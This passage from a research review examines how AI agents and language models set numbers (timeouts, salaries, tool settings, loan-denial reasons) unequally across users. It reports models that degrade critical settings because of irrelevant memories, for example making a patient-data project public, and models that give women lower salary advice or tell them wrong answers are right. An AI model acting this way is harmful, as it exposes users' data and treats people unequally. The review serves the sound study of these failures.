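| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 38% |

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers selected the scenarios to provoke drift. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each scenario, GPT-5.2 attempted it, and a judge rated the drift from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). Claude then revised the scenario up to three times, and the researchers kept the version with the highest rating. The average rating rose from 1.9 before revision to 3.9 after the third revision, so an ordinary set of memories probably has a much weaker effect. The researchers tuned the scenarios on GPT-5.2 alone, but most of the other models drifted more than it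 did, which suggests that the weakness is general.

Some of the drift comes from shared vocabulary. The generator could see the tool's settings when it wrote the memories, and its instructions encouraged it to reuse their words. In one scenario, for example, Marcus does a "quick scan" of his novels and the tool has a "quick" check. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues replaced each scenario's memories with those from another scenario about the same habit, and checked that the new memories shared no words with the request or the possible values. The excess drift over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 for GPT-5.4. Both models therefore respond to the habit itself, but more than half of GPT-5.4's excess drift depended on the wording.

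Drift can occur even when only some of the memories express a habit. In the 21 scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 88% of critical settings worse when a quarter of the memories expressed the habit, and 89% when all of them did. Drift also persisted when the researchers planted the habits through casual conversation and let three widely used memory systems select what to store. These systems often dropped the context, storing a remark about showers as a general preference for speed.

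Other studies of memory find related problems. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents with memory make more bad tool calls, again because of traits such as thrift or risk tolerance. In *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests conversation, memory systems retrieved even completely irrelevant memories. *The Memory Trap* (2026) finds that agents overgeneralise from a user's preferences both when writing memories and when using them.

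### A worse setting, but by how much?

The measure counts how often a setting gets worse and ignores the size of the change. A timeout that falls from 30 seconds to 29 counts the same as one that falls to 1. This makes it a poor measure for numbers that vary from call to call. The timeouts in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 6 seconds. Even if memories have no effect, the second of two calls will be lower 50% of the time. If memories lower the average timeout by 1.5 seconds, the rate will rise only to 57%. But if the agent always answers 30 seconds, a cut of one second will raise the rate from zero to 100%.

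The neutral rates in the experiment were no higher than 12%, which suggests that most of the critical settings had a few fixed values that the models usually repeated. The published examples fit this. One fraud-screening tool's timeout setting determines only whether the tool clears or holds an order when a check times out. The number of verification passes must be 1, 2 or 3. Dabas and colleagues mention lower timeouts and fewer retries as kinds of drift, but they don't report how many of their settings are numbers or how much those numbers changed.

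Improvements also count as zero. That suits a study of damage, but an audit of discrimination has to measure them, because an agent could discriminate by giving one group better settings than the default.

### Real tools with vulnerable settings

To see whether real tools have settings of this kind, Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 tools in a public registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each tool's description and flagged 608, or 10%, as highly susceptible. The researchers then tried to provoke drift in GPT-5.2 with 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others.

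In one test, a user asked GPT-5.2 to create a project on GitLab, a site where programmers store code, for software that processes patient data. The model made the project private when it had no memories of his habits, but public when it had memories that he never locks his front door and shares his hobby code with everyone. In another test, the model lowered the priority of a task to fix a fraud problem from high to low. All the tests used copies of the tools' descriptions, so no real project changed.

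The scan probably missed many susceptible tools. If 6% of the 5,454 unflagged tools can drift, it missed about 330, compared with about 510 susceptible tools among those it flagged. This estimate is very rough because it rests on three cases. The scan is even less informative about timeouts and retries. It covered only settings with a fixed list of values, not continuous numbers, and its instructions described a slight change in a timeout as having little effect on the result. That may be true of a single search, but a customer whose timeouts are always too short will lose requests every day.

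### Evidence from inside a model

Dabas and colleagues also examined how memories affect the internal calculations of Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote out each tool call up to a critical setting, so that the next token would decide its value, and recorded the activations, the numbers that the network computes at that point. First they told the model outright to follow a habit, such as always choosing the fastest option, and then to do the opposite. The difference between the average activations gives a direction $v$ for that habit. They then measured how far a set of memories $\mathcal{M}$ moved the activations in that direction, compared with having no memories:

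$$v=\bar{a}_{\text{habit}}-\bar{a}_{\text{opposite}},\qquad \pi_{\mathcal{M}}=\frac{(a_{\mathcal{M}}-a_{\varnothing})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

For all five habits, the habit memories moved the activations further along $v$ than the neutral memories did. A story about short showers had an internal effect similar to that of an order to hurry. To test whether this shift causes the drift, the researchers pushed the activations the other way in 66 calls with a degraded setting, which restored the correct value in 49. This is good evidence of a mechanism in one open model, but other models may work differently.

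The model also paid more attention to memories that shared words with the setting. Replacing those words with synonyms only reduced the excess drift from 33 to 24 percentage points.

### Two partial defences

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to ignore irrelevant memories. When Dabas and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to classify each memory by relevance before filling in the settings, the share that got worse fell from 50% to 33%. This was still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

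The second defence uses another model to remove irrelevant memories before they reach the agent. This filter removed every habit memory in the benchmark, where private life and work never overlap. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a memory that a dinner guest follows the philosopher Peter Singer is relevant to the menu because it implies that the guest is vegetarian, but the memory does not contain the word "dinner".

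Protected traits would make filtering even harder, as they do for robots. A memory that a user is blind is irrelevant to how thoroughly an agent should check a price list, but it may be a good reason to give the user more time to complete a web form.

### From habits to protected traits

None of this is evidence of discrimination by race, gender or disability, because thrift and impatience aren't protected traits. These effects could still lead to unequal treatment. Suppose 40% of one group of users and 20% of another have memories about saving money, and the agent degrades 50% of critical settings for users with these memories and 7% for everyone else. The first group would then get degraded settings 24% of the time and the second 16%. The agent would be responding only to thrift, but the result would resemble disparate impact. The 50% comes from the worst-case benchmark, so a real gap would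 probably be smaller.

An agent might also infer a user's habits from their identity, for example by assuming that a retired user wants the cheapest option. Dabas and colleagues didn't test this. The studies that vary demographics in agents measure other outcomes, and two of the three below use persona prompts. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gives the example "You are a Black physician". Its alternative is to make the model the assistant of a Black physician, which is closer to how people use agents.

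#### Agents told who they are

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, told three models to take on one of 23 identities, such as "Asian", "Muslim" or "farmer", and then tested them on tasks including housework in a simulated home, online shopping, operating a computer, querying a database and playing a card game. Scores fell most in the card game, where DeepSeek V3 scored 71.2 with no identity and 45.0 when told it was from Africa.

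The direction of these effects wasn't consistent. DeepSeek V3 played better as "White" than with any other racial or geographic identity, while Qwen3 played worst as "White", falling from 61.7 to 37.9. The comparison condition left out the whole opening exchange about roles instead of using a placebo role, so part of each change may come from adding any role at all. Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini scored lower with every racial or geographic identity than with none.

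Cao and colleagues attribute some results to stereotypes, but their samples may be too small to support this. GPT-4o-mini did worse at housework tasks in the role of a man than in the role of a woman. All the published housework scores are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each role was tested on about 50 tasks. If so, the model completed 23 tasks as a man and 28 as a woman, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study recorded whether tasks succeeded, but did not measure timeouts, retry counts or other numeric settings.

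#### An atlas of everyday choices

The broadest study of agents is more recent. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, generated situations from a US government list of everyday activities, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. For each race, gender identity or political ideology, GPT-5.4 played 20 different people and chose between two actions. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that chose a given action, the gap is

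$$DPD=\max_g r_g-\min_g r_g$$

The atlas contains 506 situations with a significant gap. For example, only 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while all the personas in the other ideological groups did. Non-binary personas repeatedly chose the more private option. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as online booking, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian personas. An agent that assumed a real user from one of these two groups preferred informal channels might phone a plumber without getting a written estimate, leaving the user with less evidence in a dispute.

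Alexander and colleagues searched for gaps, so the atlas can't show how common they are. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and could rewrite a failed situation up to three times. With four attempts per combination at the 5% level, chance alone could produce about 150 significant results. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of several groups, so it can be large by chance, which the significance test allows for. For six groups of 20 that all choose at random, it averages about 28 percentage points.

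When the researchers reran 306 of the situations on two other models, the groups came out in the same order in 93% of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94% on Qwen3.8-Max, so most of the gaps are unlikely to be noise. But both models received the same personas as before, which a language model had written with their own personalities and preferences. If it wrote the non-binary characters as private people, any model that followed the descriptions would choose privacy. The stereotype may therefore come more from the descriptions than from the models' decisions.

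The researchers also asked 500 people which cases most deserved review. People shown the same pair of cases agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance, and some dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed. A public vote would therefore be an unreliable way to choose which settings to audit. The atlas has no numeric settings, although a choice between two actions resembles an on/off setting.

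#### Code for different users

In the third study, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) varied the user's identity. They asked two models to solve 1,055 programming problems for a developer with a stated background. They combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience into 18 personas, and compared the results with those from a prompt that gave no background. They tried five ways of presenting the background and chose the one that produced the most references to it, so this study is also closer to a stress test than to ordinary use.

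Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems with no persona and fewer with every persona. The detailed results show an average drop of about 1.7 percentage points, though the text gives 1.54. Only the 3.6-point drop for a junior, non-binary Indian developer was significant after correction. The averages by gender were 66.1% for men, 66.0% for women and 65.7% for non-binary people, so having any persona seems to matter more than the persona's gender.

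GPT-OSS-120B appeared to do the opposite, solving about 4.5 percentage points more problems with a persona than without one. Missing answers may explain most of this difference. The model ran out of space on 275 problems without a persona and about 203 with the average persona, and the published percentages are consistent with counting missing answers as failures. Among the answers it completed, the success rate was 49.6% without a persona and about 51% with one.

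Gemini's code also scored lower on a maintainability index, which uses a program's length and complexity to estimate how easy it is to change. The average was 75.6 with no user background and 65.8 when the user was a junior Spanish woman. Gupta and colleagues call the effects on maintainability negligible in their abstract, but this one is large by their own scale. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the model often wrote comments in the user's language, which can change the line count. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference.

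Programs written by a model can contain timeouts and retry limits, which would keep affecting users long after the model had finished. The study didn't measure these settings, and its puzzles, which come from programming competitions, would rarely need them.

### The missing audit

Two searches of recent preprints found no audit that compares timeouts, retries, spending limits or queue priority by the user's identity, though one may exist elsewhere. Morla and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of whether agents discriminate when they act, but the numbers it compares are scores for people rather than tool settings. They warn against treating a pass as clearance to deploy a system. *DUCX* (2026) uses logs of each tool and its output to trace unfairness by sex and age in agents that read chest X-rays. An auditor could extend such logs to include the settings of each call.

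The three conditions used by Dabas and colleagues would suit the missing audit. An auditor could replace the habit memories with matched pairs that suggest a protected trait, such as Marcus visiting his wife's family every spring in Lagos or in Oslo. The difference in settings between the two versions would estimate the effect of the identity cue. Comparing each version with the neutral memories would show whether it changed the settings more than ordinary personal details do. The no-memory condition would show what the agent does by default. Reassigning memories between scenarios would help separate the effect of identity from that of a shared word.

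Parts of the method would have to change. The auditor should record the number itself and keep both increases and decreases. The scenarios should come from ordinary work rather than from a search for the largest effect. Five calls per condition would be far too few for one tool, since detecting a gap of 1.5 seconds in the earlier timeout example takes about 250 independent draws per group. Each group would also need many different sets of memories, for the same reason that an audit of names needs many names.

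With an open model, the auditor could also check whether identity affects a setting because the model associates that identity with a habit. If memories of being retired moved the activations in the direction for thrift, even though none mentioned money, the model would probably be inferring thrift from age. The auditor could then push the activations back and rerun the call to measure how much of the gap in the setting came from that inference.

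## Experiments that compare a model's words with its numbers

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the timeouts and retries that agents choose, so a company deploying an agent may rely instead on the bias tests that the model's developer has run. Those tests mostly examine what a model writes, or which of a few listed answers it picks. They would be a fair substitute if a model that treats groups alike in its words also treated them alike in its numbers. Several studies have tested the same models on both words and numbers.

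### The bias tests that developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, has three evaluations under the heading of bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Anthropic listed the same three in a card from June. None of the three headings mentions a salary, a price or any other quantity. The chapter on model safety in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, including those with images, users under 18 and unsafe actions by agents. It has no test of whether answers change with a protected trait.

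BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, gives a model a short story about two people from different groups and a question with three possible answers. Half of the stories don't settle the question. An old man and a young man might both have taken a computer course, for example, and the question is which of them struggled. The right answer is that the story doesn't say. In the other half, an extra sentence settles the matter, and the benchmark checks whether the model accepts it even when it contradicts a stereotype. For the unsettled stories, the bias score is

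$$s=(1-a)\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{stereotype}}}{n_{\text{named}}}-1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions on which the model correctly answers that the story doesn't give enough information, $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name one of the two people, and $n_{\text{stereotype}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. If a model avoids guessing 95% of the time and follows the stereotype in 80% of its guesses, the score is 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that never guesses scores zero. But when a user asks what salary to request, even a model that has learned not to guess on BBQ has to give a figure.

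OpenAI has also tested how its models respond to real requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations as if the users had different names. Another model then compared each pair of answers and judged whether the difference reinforced a harmful stereotype. To cancel out random variation, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as advising John to become a nurse and Mary a doctor. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on random English prompts, and no significant gender difference in the accuracy or clarity of the answers.

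That average covers many kinds of requests, and questions about pay are presumably a small part of it. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, on which GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Small changes in wording also mattered. When a user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", the user's name (Ashley or Anthony) affected whether ChatGPT took "ece" to mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The difference disappeared when the request was for "some" projects instead of five.

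*HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark that combines 12 datasets, assigns weights of 3, 2 and 1 to uses with severe, moderate and mild potential harm. It classes general-purpose chatbots as mild because bias there affects users' perceptions or satisfaction and users usually have other sources of information. *HALF* acknowledges that these categories are subjective. The mild rating seems too low for salary advice, since a person who asks a chatbot what salary to request can lose money by following the answer.

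### Few gaps on a benchmark, many in salaries

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) report the sharpest contrast between models' benchmark scores and the quantities they set. They first told four models to take on an identity, with sentences such as "You are a female", and gave them 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of school and university subjects. They then compared the scores for identities of the same type, such as Black and Hispanic, in each of 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons, 5 showed statistically significant differences, and only 2 remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

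The same four models also advised users on what salary to request for a junior or senior specialist's job in Denver, in fields such as law and medicine. This time the user stated an identity, and each model answered 30 times for every combination of identity and job. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, when chance would produce about 20. The models often suggested substantially less for women than for men, and less for refugees than for expatriates. Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the identities with the highest average salaries into a "Male Asian expatriate" and those with the lowest into a "Female Hispanic refugee". The models suggested significantly more for the expatriate in 35 of 40 cases.

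These counts exaggerate the contrast, because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Each benchmark comparison covered 100 questions, and only questions that a model got right under one identity and wrong under the other could affect the result. The exact version of the test required at least six questions to change, all in the same direction, for a significant result. The models rarely changed that many, which explains how only 5 results could be significant when a 5% threshold would ordinarily produce about 36 by chance.

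The salary test could detect much smaller effects. Thirty draws per group are too few to find a modest gap when answers are noisy, but even a tiny difference can be statistically significant when a model returns almost the same round number every time. All 30 draws used the same wording, and the salary experiment had no placebo identity such as "I am a human". Some of the 111 differences may therefore come from sensitivity to the added words.

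Even so, the benchmark result shows that each model scored about the same as a woman and as a man. Adding up the published scores for all 18 subjects shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 66.8% of the questions correctly in both roles, while GPT-4o Mini answered 70.2% correctly as a woman and 69.8% as a man. Those scores alone give no reason to expect unequal salary advice.

The contrast is harder to attribute to the difference between words and numbers. On the benchmark, the models answered with letters from A to D and wrote no prose. The identity also belonged to the model on the benchmark but to the user in the salary questions. Finally, every benchmark question has a right answer, whereas a salary request doesn't. This last difference may matter most, since gaps in prices and police priorities also shrank when the facts in the prompt nearly determined the answer. To separate these explanations,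 researchers would also need to test open questions that models answer in words and questions with a correct number, such as sums.

A third experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues kept the MMLU questions but moved the identity to the user, who gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. The model could reply only yes or no. This experiment produced more significant differences between men and women than the first, and in all of them the models told women more often than men that they were right, even when the answer was wrong. A gap can therefore appear on questions with a right answer, even when the output contains no number. Such a gap would harm a student who needs to know about her mistakes, and an audit of salaries would not detect it.

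### One résumé, a salary and a recommendation

Keita and colleagues made a closer comparison in November 2026 by collecting both salaries and written judgements about the same candidates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, presenting the candidate as a man or a woman from one of six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's past jobs and qualifications stayed the same, but the name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive wording changed. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

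Five models received every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in that of a senior expert with fairness training. In separate requests, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences. When told to consider the whole profile, every model in both roles estimated a higher average salary for the male versions. The ten gaps ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average, or $756 to $2,715. For comparison, the European Union's directive on pay transparency requires employers to carry out a joint pay assessment when they can't justify a gap of at least 5% in a category of workers.

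The recommendations differed less clearly by gender. Keita and colleagues used a dictionary to sort the adjectives into categories such as warmth (sociability and morality) and agency (assertiveness). Warm adjectives made up a larger share for women in all ten cases, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and agentic adjectives made up a larger share for men, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. The word "strong" accounted for about two thirds of the agentic adjectives. The overall tone was almost identical. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the recommendations for women were more positive in nine of the ten cases, by less than 0.01. A test of sentiment would therefore have found a negligible advantage for women, who had the lower salary estimates.

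Much of the difference in adjectives came from the résumés, because the models repeated words such as "empathetic" from the female versions and "decisive" from the male versions. When the researchers removed both sets of inserted adjectives from both recommendations in a pair, the ordinary recruiter's warmth gap fell to between 0 and 1.26 points and the agency gap to between 0.01 and 0.53. However, 70% of DeepSeek's warmth gap remained, so it added some warmth of its own when it described women.

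#### The name and the descriptive words

To find out which cues mattered, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptive wording between the male and female versions of 300 résumés, so a man's name and pronouns could appear with the words written for a woman. They used only the white and Black versions and tested four of the models. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter. A positive figure means a higher value for the male name or the male wording, and figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

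| Model | Salary: name and pronouns | Salary: descriptive words | Warm adjectives: name and pronouns | Warm adjectives: descriptive words | Agentic adjectives: name and pronouns | Agentic adjectives: descriptive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.4%) | +1.0% | (+0.6 points) | −3.6 points | (−0.8 points) | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | (0.0) | (−0.3) | (−0.4) | (−0.7) |
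| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | (−0.4) | −1.6 | (−0.1) | +2.1 |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | (+0.2) | −5.3 | (+0.2) | +3.8 |

A male name with male pronouns raised the salary in three of the four models, by $911 to $1,208, but had no detectable effect on the share of warm or agentic adjectives in any of them. In the senior expert role, the name and pronouns raised the salary only in Llama, by $1,731. Where the name and pronouns had a significant effect on salary, they accounted for 32% to 59% of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. The only significant effect of the name on these adjectives in either role was that GPT-4o-mini used slightly fewer agentic adjectives for a male name.

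This is the best evidence so far that a text measure can miss a gap in a number. The models, résumés and identity cues were the same, and only the salary changed. But counting adjectives is a crude way to read a recommendation, and a careful reader might notice a difference in what the model praised. With 300 résumés, the estimates for adjectives were uncertain by 0.4 to 0.9 points either way. For the ordinary recruiter, they rule out effects as large as the gaps in the main experiment but not smaller ones.

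The descriptive words "technical lead" and "people manager" can refer to different jobs, so a model that sets a higher salary for one may be responding to apparent responsibilities. The salary gap from the name and pronouns cannot be justified this way. An auditor who varied the descriptive words, name and pronouns together could not separate the two effects.

Text can also suggest a gap where there may be none, as with the job lists. In GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. Most of the difference may be ordinary variation. In a small test on eight résumés, lists for a man and a woman had an overlap of 0.53, about the same as the 0.52 for two lists from the same prompt. The male versions did get a managerial job as the first suggestion slightly more often, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points.

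### Advice that differs in both

In some cases a model's words are as unequal as its numbers. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested how models prepare people to negotiate a job offer. Its second experiment, which had preregistered hypotheses, sent 80,000 requests to four models. Each request used a man's or a woman's name with matching pronouns and asked for a target salary and a range. All the names were ones Americans associate with white people.

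All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and averaged $5,820. The smallest gap is still larger than the typical gap of about $1,000 that Geiger and colleagues found in older versions of ChatGPT, although the jobs and prompts were different. The models also gave men wider salary ranges. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues interpret the wider ranges as encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. The higher targets could explain part of the difference, since a range of plus or minus 15% is wider in dollars around a larger salary.

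The models also ranked 25 things to negotiate besides the target salary. They put remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. In total, 10 items ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Five hundred American adults then rated how strongly each item suggested a traditional caregiver or a breadwinner. Items that more strongly suggested a caregiver tended to rank higher for women, with a correlation of −0.71 between the ratings and the models' preference for offering an item to men.

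An earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended requests found similar differences in ordinary prose. The prompts gave the person's gender, age and occupation but nothing about their family. Advice to women contained 80% of all mentions of childcare support, while advice to men contained 89% of all mentions of client engagement, which can lead to promotion. The salaries recommended to men were also $2,408 higher on average. Standard benefits such as pensions and health insurance came up about equally often for both.

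Even if the models are predicting what people want, because women on average value flexibility more, Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination. They also cite a working paper by Amen Jalal, in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when the long-term cost in pay was made clear. A model could avoid the problem by asking about the person's priorities or by giving everyone the same list.

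The salary gap is harder to defend this way. A woman may prefer parental leave to company shares, but there is no similar reason to think she would prefer a lower salary for the same job. The lower salaries may reflect a trade for more flexibility. An auditor could test this by stating in every prompt that the job's hours and leave are fixed.

### Why a text test can miss a gap

One likely reason is that developers train models to avoid offensive wording, and a number contains none. Eloundou and colleagues compared OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that harmful stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. In one example, the user typed only "44:4". Before this training, GPT-4o-mini interpreted the figures as a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and as a reference to chromosomes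 and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. Afterwards, it answered 11 to both. A human or automated rater can see the stereotype in the first pair of answers. But if a model suggests $118,000 to Melissa and $120,000 to Anthony, a rater would find no stereotype in either answer.

Keita and colleagues cite two studies that fit this explanation. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that models that pass explicit tests of bias still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. A 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and that training on human preferences hid this bias without removing it. Neither study measured a quantity such as pay. A direct test would compare the salaries and written advice that the same model gives before and after its training, to see whether the pay gap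 shrank as much as the stereotypes did.

Another reason is that many graders read one answer at a time. Advice to ask for childcare support is sensible on its own, and so is a target of $150,000. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare what it offers men and women, but a job candidate never sees the advice that an identical candidate of the other gender received. A safety grader that examines answers separately can't make that comparison either.

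A reader who compares two answers side by side can easily miss a bias in the numbers. In the experiment by Born and colleagues, the standardised salary gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the salaries follow normal distributions, the man's figure would be higher in only 54% to 65% of random pairs. The woman's would be higher in many others, so a grader could reasonably judge each pair to be noise. The gap becomes clear only when somebody extracts the numbers from the text and averages them over many pairs. Eloundou and colleagues similarly found that differences in language, such as simpler wording for one group, were detectable only across several thousand conversations.

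Sometimes a model gives a number with no text to grade. Sorokovikova and colleagues told the models to reply with only a dollar figure, as many salary audits do, because bare numbers are easier to analyse. A software agent that fills in a timeout also writes only a number. When a model does explain a salary, the explanation may fit any figure. For example, "this reflects your experience and the local market" fits $118,000 and $120,000 equally well.

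### When the reasons reveal more than the decision

A model can also make decisions that look fair but give unequal reasons for them. *Hidden in the Reasons*, the mortgage audit of four small open models, found this in one model. The researchers took real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighbourhood's relative income and share of minority residents with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. They changed nothing about the applicant. This produced 8,373 matched pairs.

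Each model approved or denied the loan, and for a denial it chose reasons from the nine standard codes that American lenders report. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. It denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly white.

Mistral 7B denied the minority-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions of applications at almost the same rate. Only two of the 15 combinations of state and group showed a significant difference, and the larger was between denial rates of 49.8% and 47.5%. But when it denied both versions of an application, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of the 15 combinations. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with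 2.56 for the white version. It chose the code "Other" in 51.3% of those denials, compared with 7.7% for the white version.

Longer and vaguer lists of reasons can harm applicants even if the number of denials is equal, because applicants use the reasons to decide what to fix before reapplying or what to dispute. "Other" doesn't help them do either. Regulation B, a US fair-lending rule, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking it.

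Some of the added reasons had no basis in the application. Llama Open Finance 8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. Three of the models cited inadequate collateral more often, although the size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both versions. Real lenders mostly hadn't given the added reasons for the same applications.

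The audit compares words with numbers only imperfectly, because the reasons were codes from a list and the decision was a yes or no, which can hide a shift that a quantity would show. The models ran at temperature 0, so Mistral's probability of denial could have risen for minority neighbourhoods without changing many decisions. Reading those probabilities, or asking for an interest rate, might have revealed a gap in the numbers too. Mistral may have chosen "Other" because it was treating the share of minority residents as a factor and no specific code covered it. That would still be evidence of bias, and the approval rates alone would not have shown it.

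The models' reasons for denials were even more informative when the prompts asked for fairness. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood and consider only the applicant's finances, its average gap in denial rates fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. But in 10 of the 15 combinations, it began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. When the prompt required compliance with fair-lending law, Qwen2.5 7B gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods fewer reasons overall but chose "Other" more often. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, it did so in 68.1% of denials, compared with 41.7% for the white versions. The researchers suggest that models may respond to such instructions by becoming less specific. The researchers used a generic chat format instead of each model's own, which may have changed how strongly the instructions affected the models.

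A controller usually gives no reasons for its settings. An auditor could ask an agent to explain each timeout, but the request might change the timeout, and the explanation would be generated text, not a record of how the model chose the number. Explanations could still suggest what to test. If they mention patience whenever the user is retired, for example, the auditor can vary the user's age and measure whether the timeout changes.

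## Evidence from systems in use

All these experiments measure the number a model writes, but in a working system, other software often changes that number before it affects anyone. Suppose a software agent always sets a timeout of 36 seconds for a customer named Logan Becker and 32 seconds for one named Jamal Washington, although their requests are identical.

### How a gap changes on its way to a customer

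| Stage | Logan | Jamal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a timeout | 36 s | 32 s | 4 s |
| The program caps it at 35 s | 35 s | 32 s | 3 s |
| The program rounds to the nearest 5 s | 35 s | 30 s | 5 s |
| The server takes 31 s to reply | success | failure | one failed request |
| The program retries with double the timeout | reply after 31 s | reply after 61 s | 30 s |

Clamping means limiting a setting to a permitted range. Here it lowers Logan's timeout, which narrows the gap between the two customers' timeouts. Rounding then widens the gap, because it lowers Jamal's timeout and leaves Logan's unchanged. If the maximum were 30 seconds, both customers would get 30 and there would be no gap.

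A request fails if its time limit is shorter than the server's reply time. Jamal's request fails only because of the rounding, since 32 seconds would have been enough. If the server replied in 10 seconds, neither customer would notice a difference.

The retry lets Jamal's request succeed but doubles his wait. The outcome could be worse if the program never retried but added each failure to the agent's next prompt, and the agent treated Jamal's connection as unreliable and wrote two seconds less each time. By his fifth request it would write 24 seconds, which the program would round to 25. The gap in what the model writes would have grown from 4 seconds to 12, and all five of his requests would have failed.

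Clamps and rounding act differently on answers that vary. In the earlier example, timeouts averaged 30 seconds for one group and 31.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 6. A maximum of 30 seconds would cut the average gap only to about 0.7 seconds, because many timeouts in both groups are already below the maximum. Rounding to the nearest five would hardly change the average gap, because it moves about as many timeouts up as down.

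An auditor should therefore record the number that the model writes, the value that the program applies and what happens to the customer. If the auditor records only the applied value, a clamp could hide the model's bias, and the gap would return if an engineer later raised the maximum. The model's number alone would not reveal the failed request. If the system feeds its history back to the model, the auditor also needs the full prompt for each call.

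### What records of real use can show

An experiment can show that a name changes a number, but the researcher has to choose the tasks and circumstances. Researchers can use logs, the records a system keeps of its own operation, to measure how often a gap occurs in practice and whom it affects.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all scored by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a classifier that was not a language model turned their results into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, and an applicant without one was unlikely to get any further.

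Overall, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method harms a group, provided the difference is also statistically significant. The overall ratio passes this test, and an earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion.

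Bommasani and colleagues then tested each job separately. Of the 772 jobs with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed the four-fifths rule after correction for multiple tests, and those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of jobs failed, and those jobs received 15% of all applications from Asian people.

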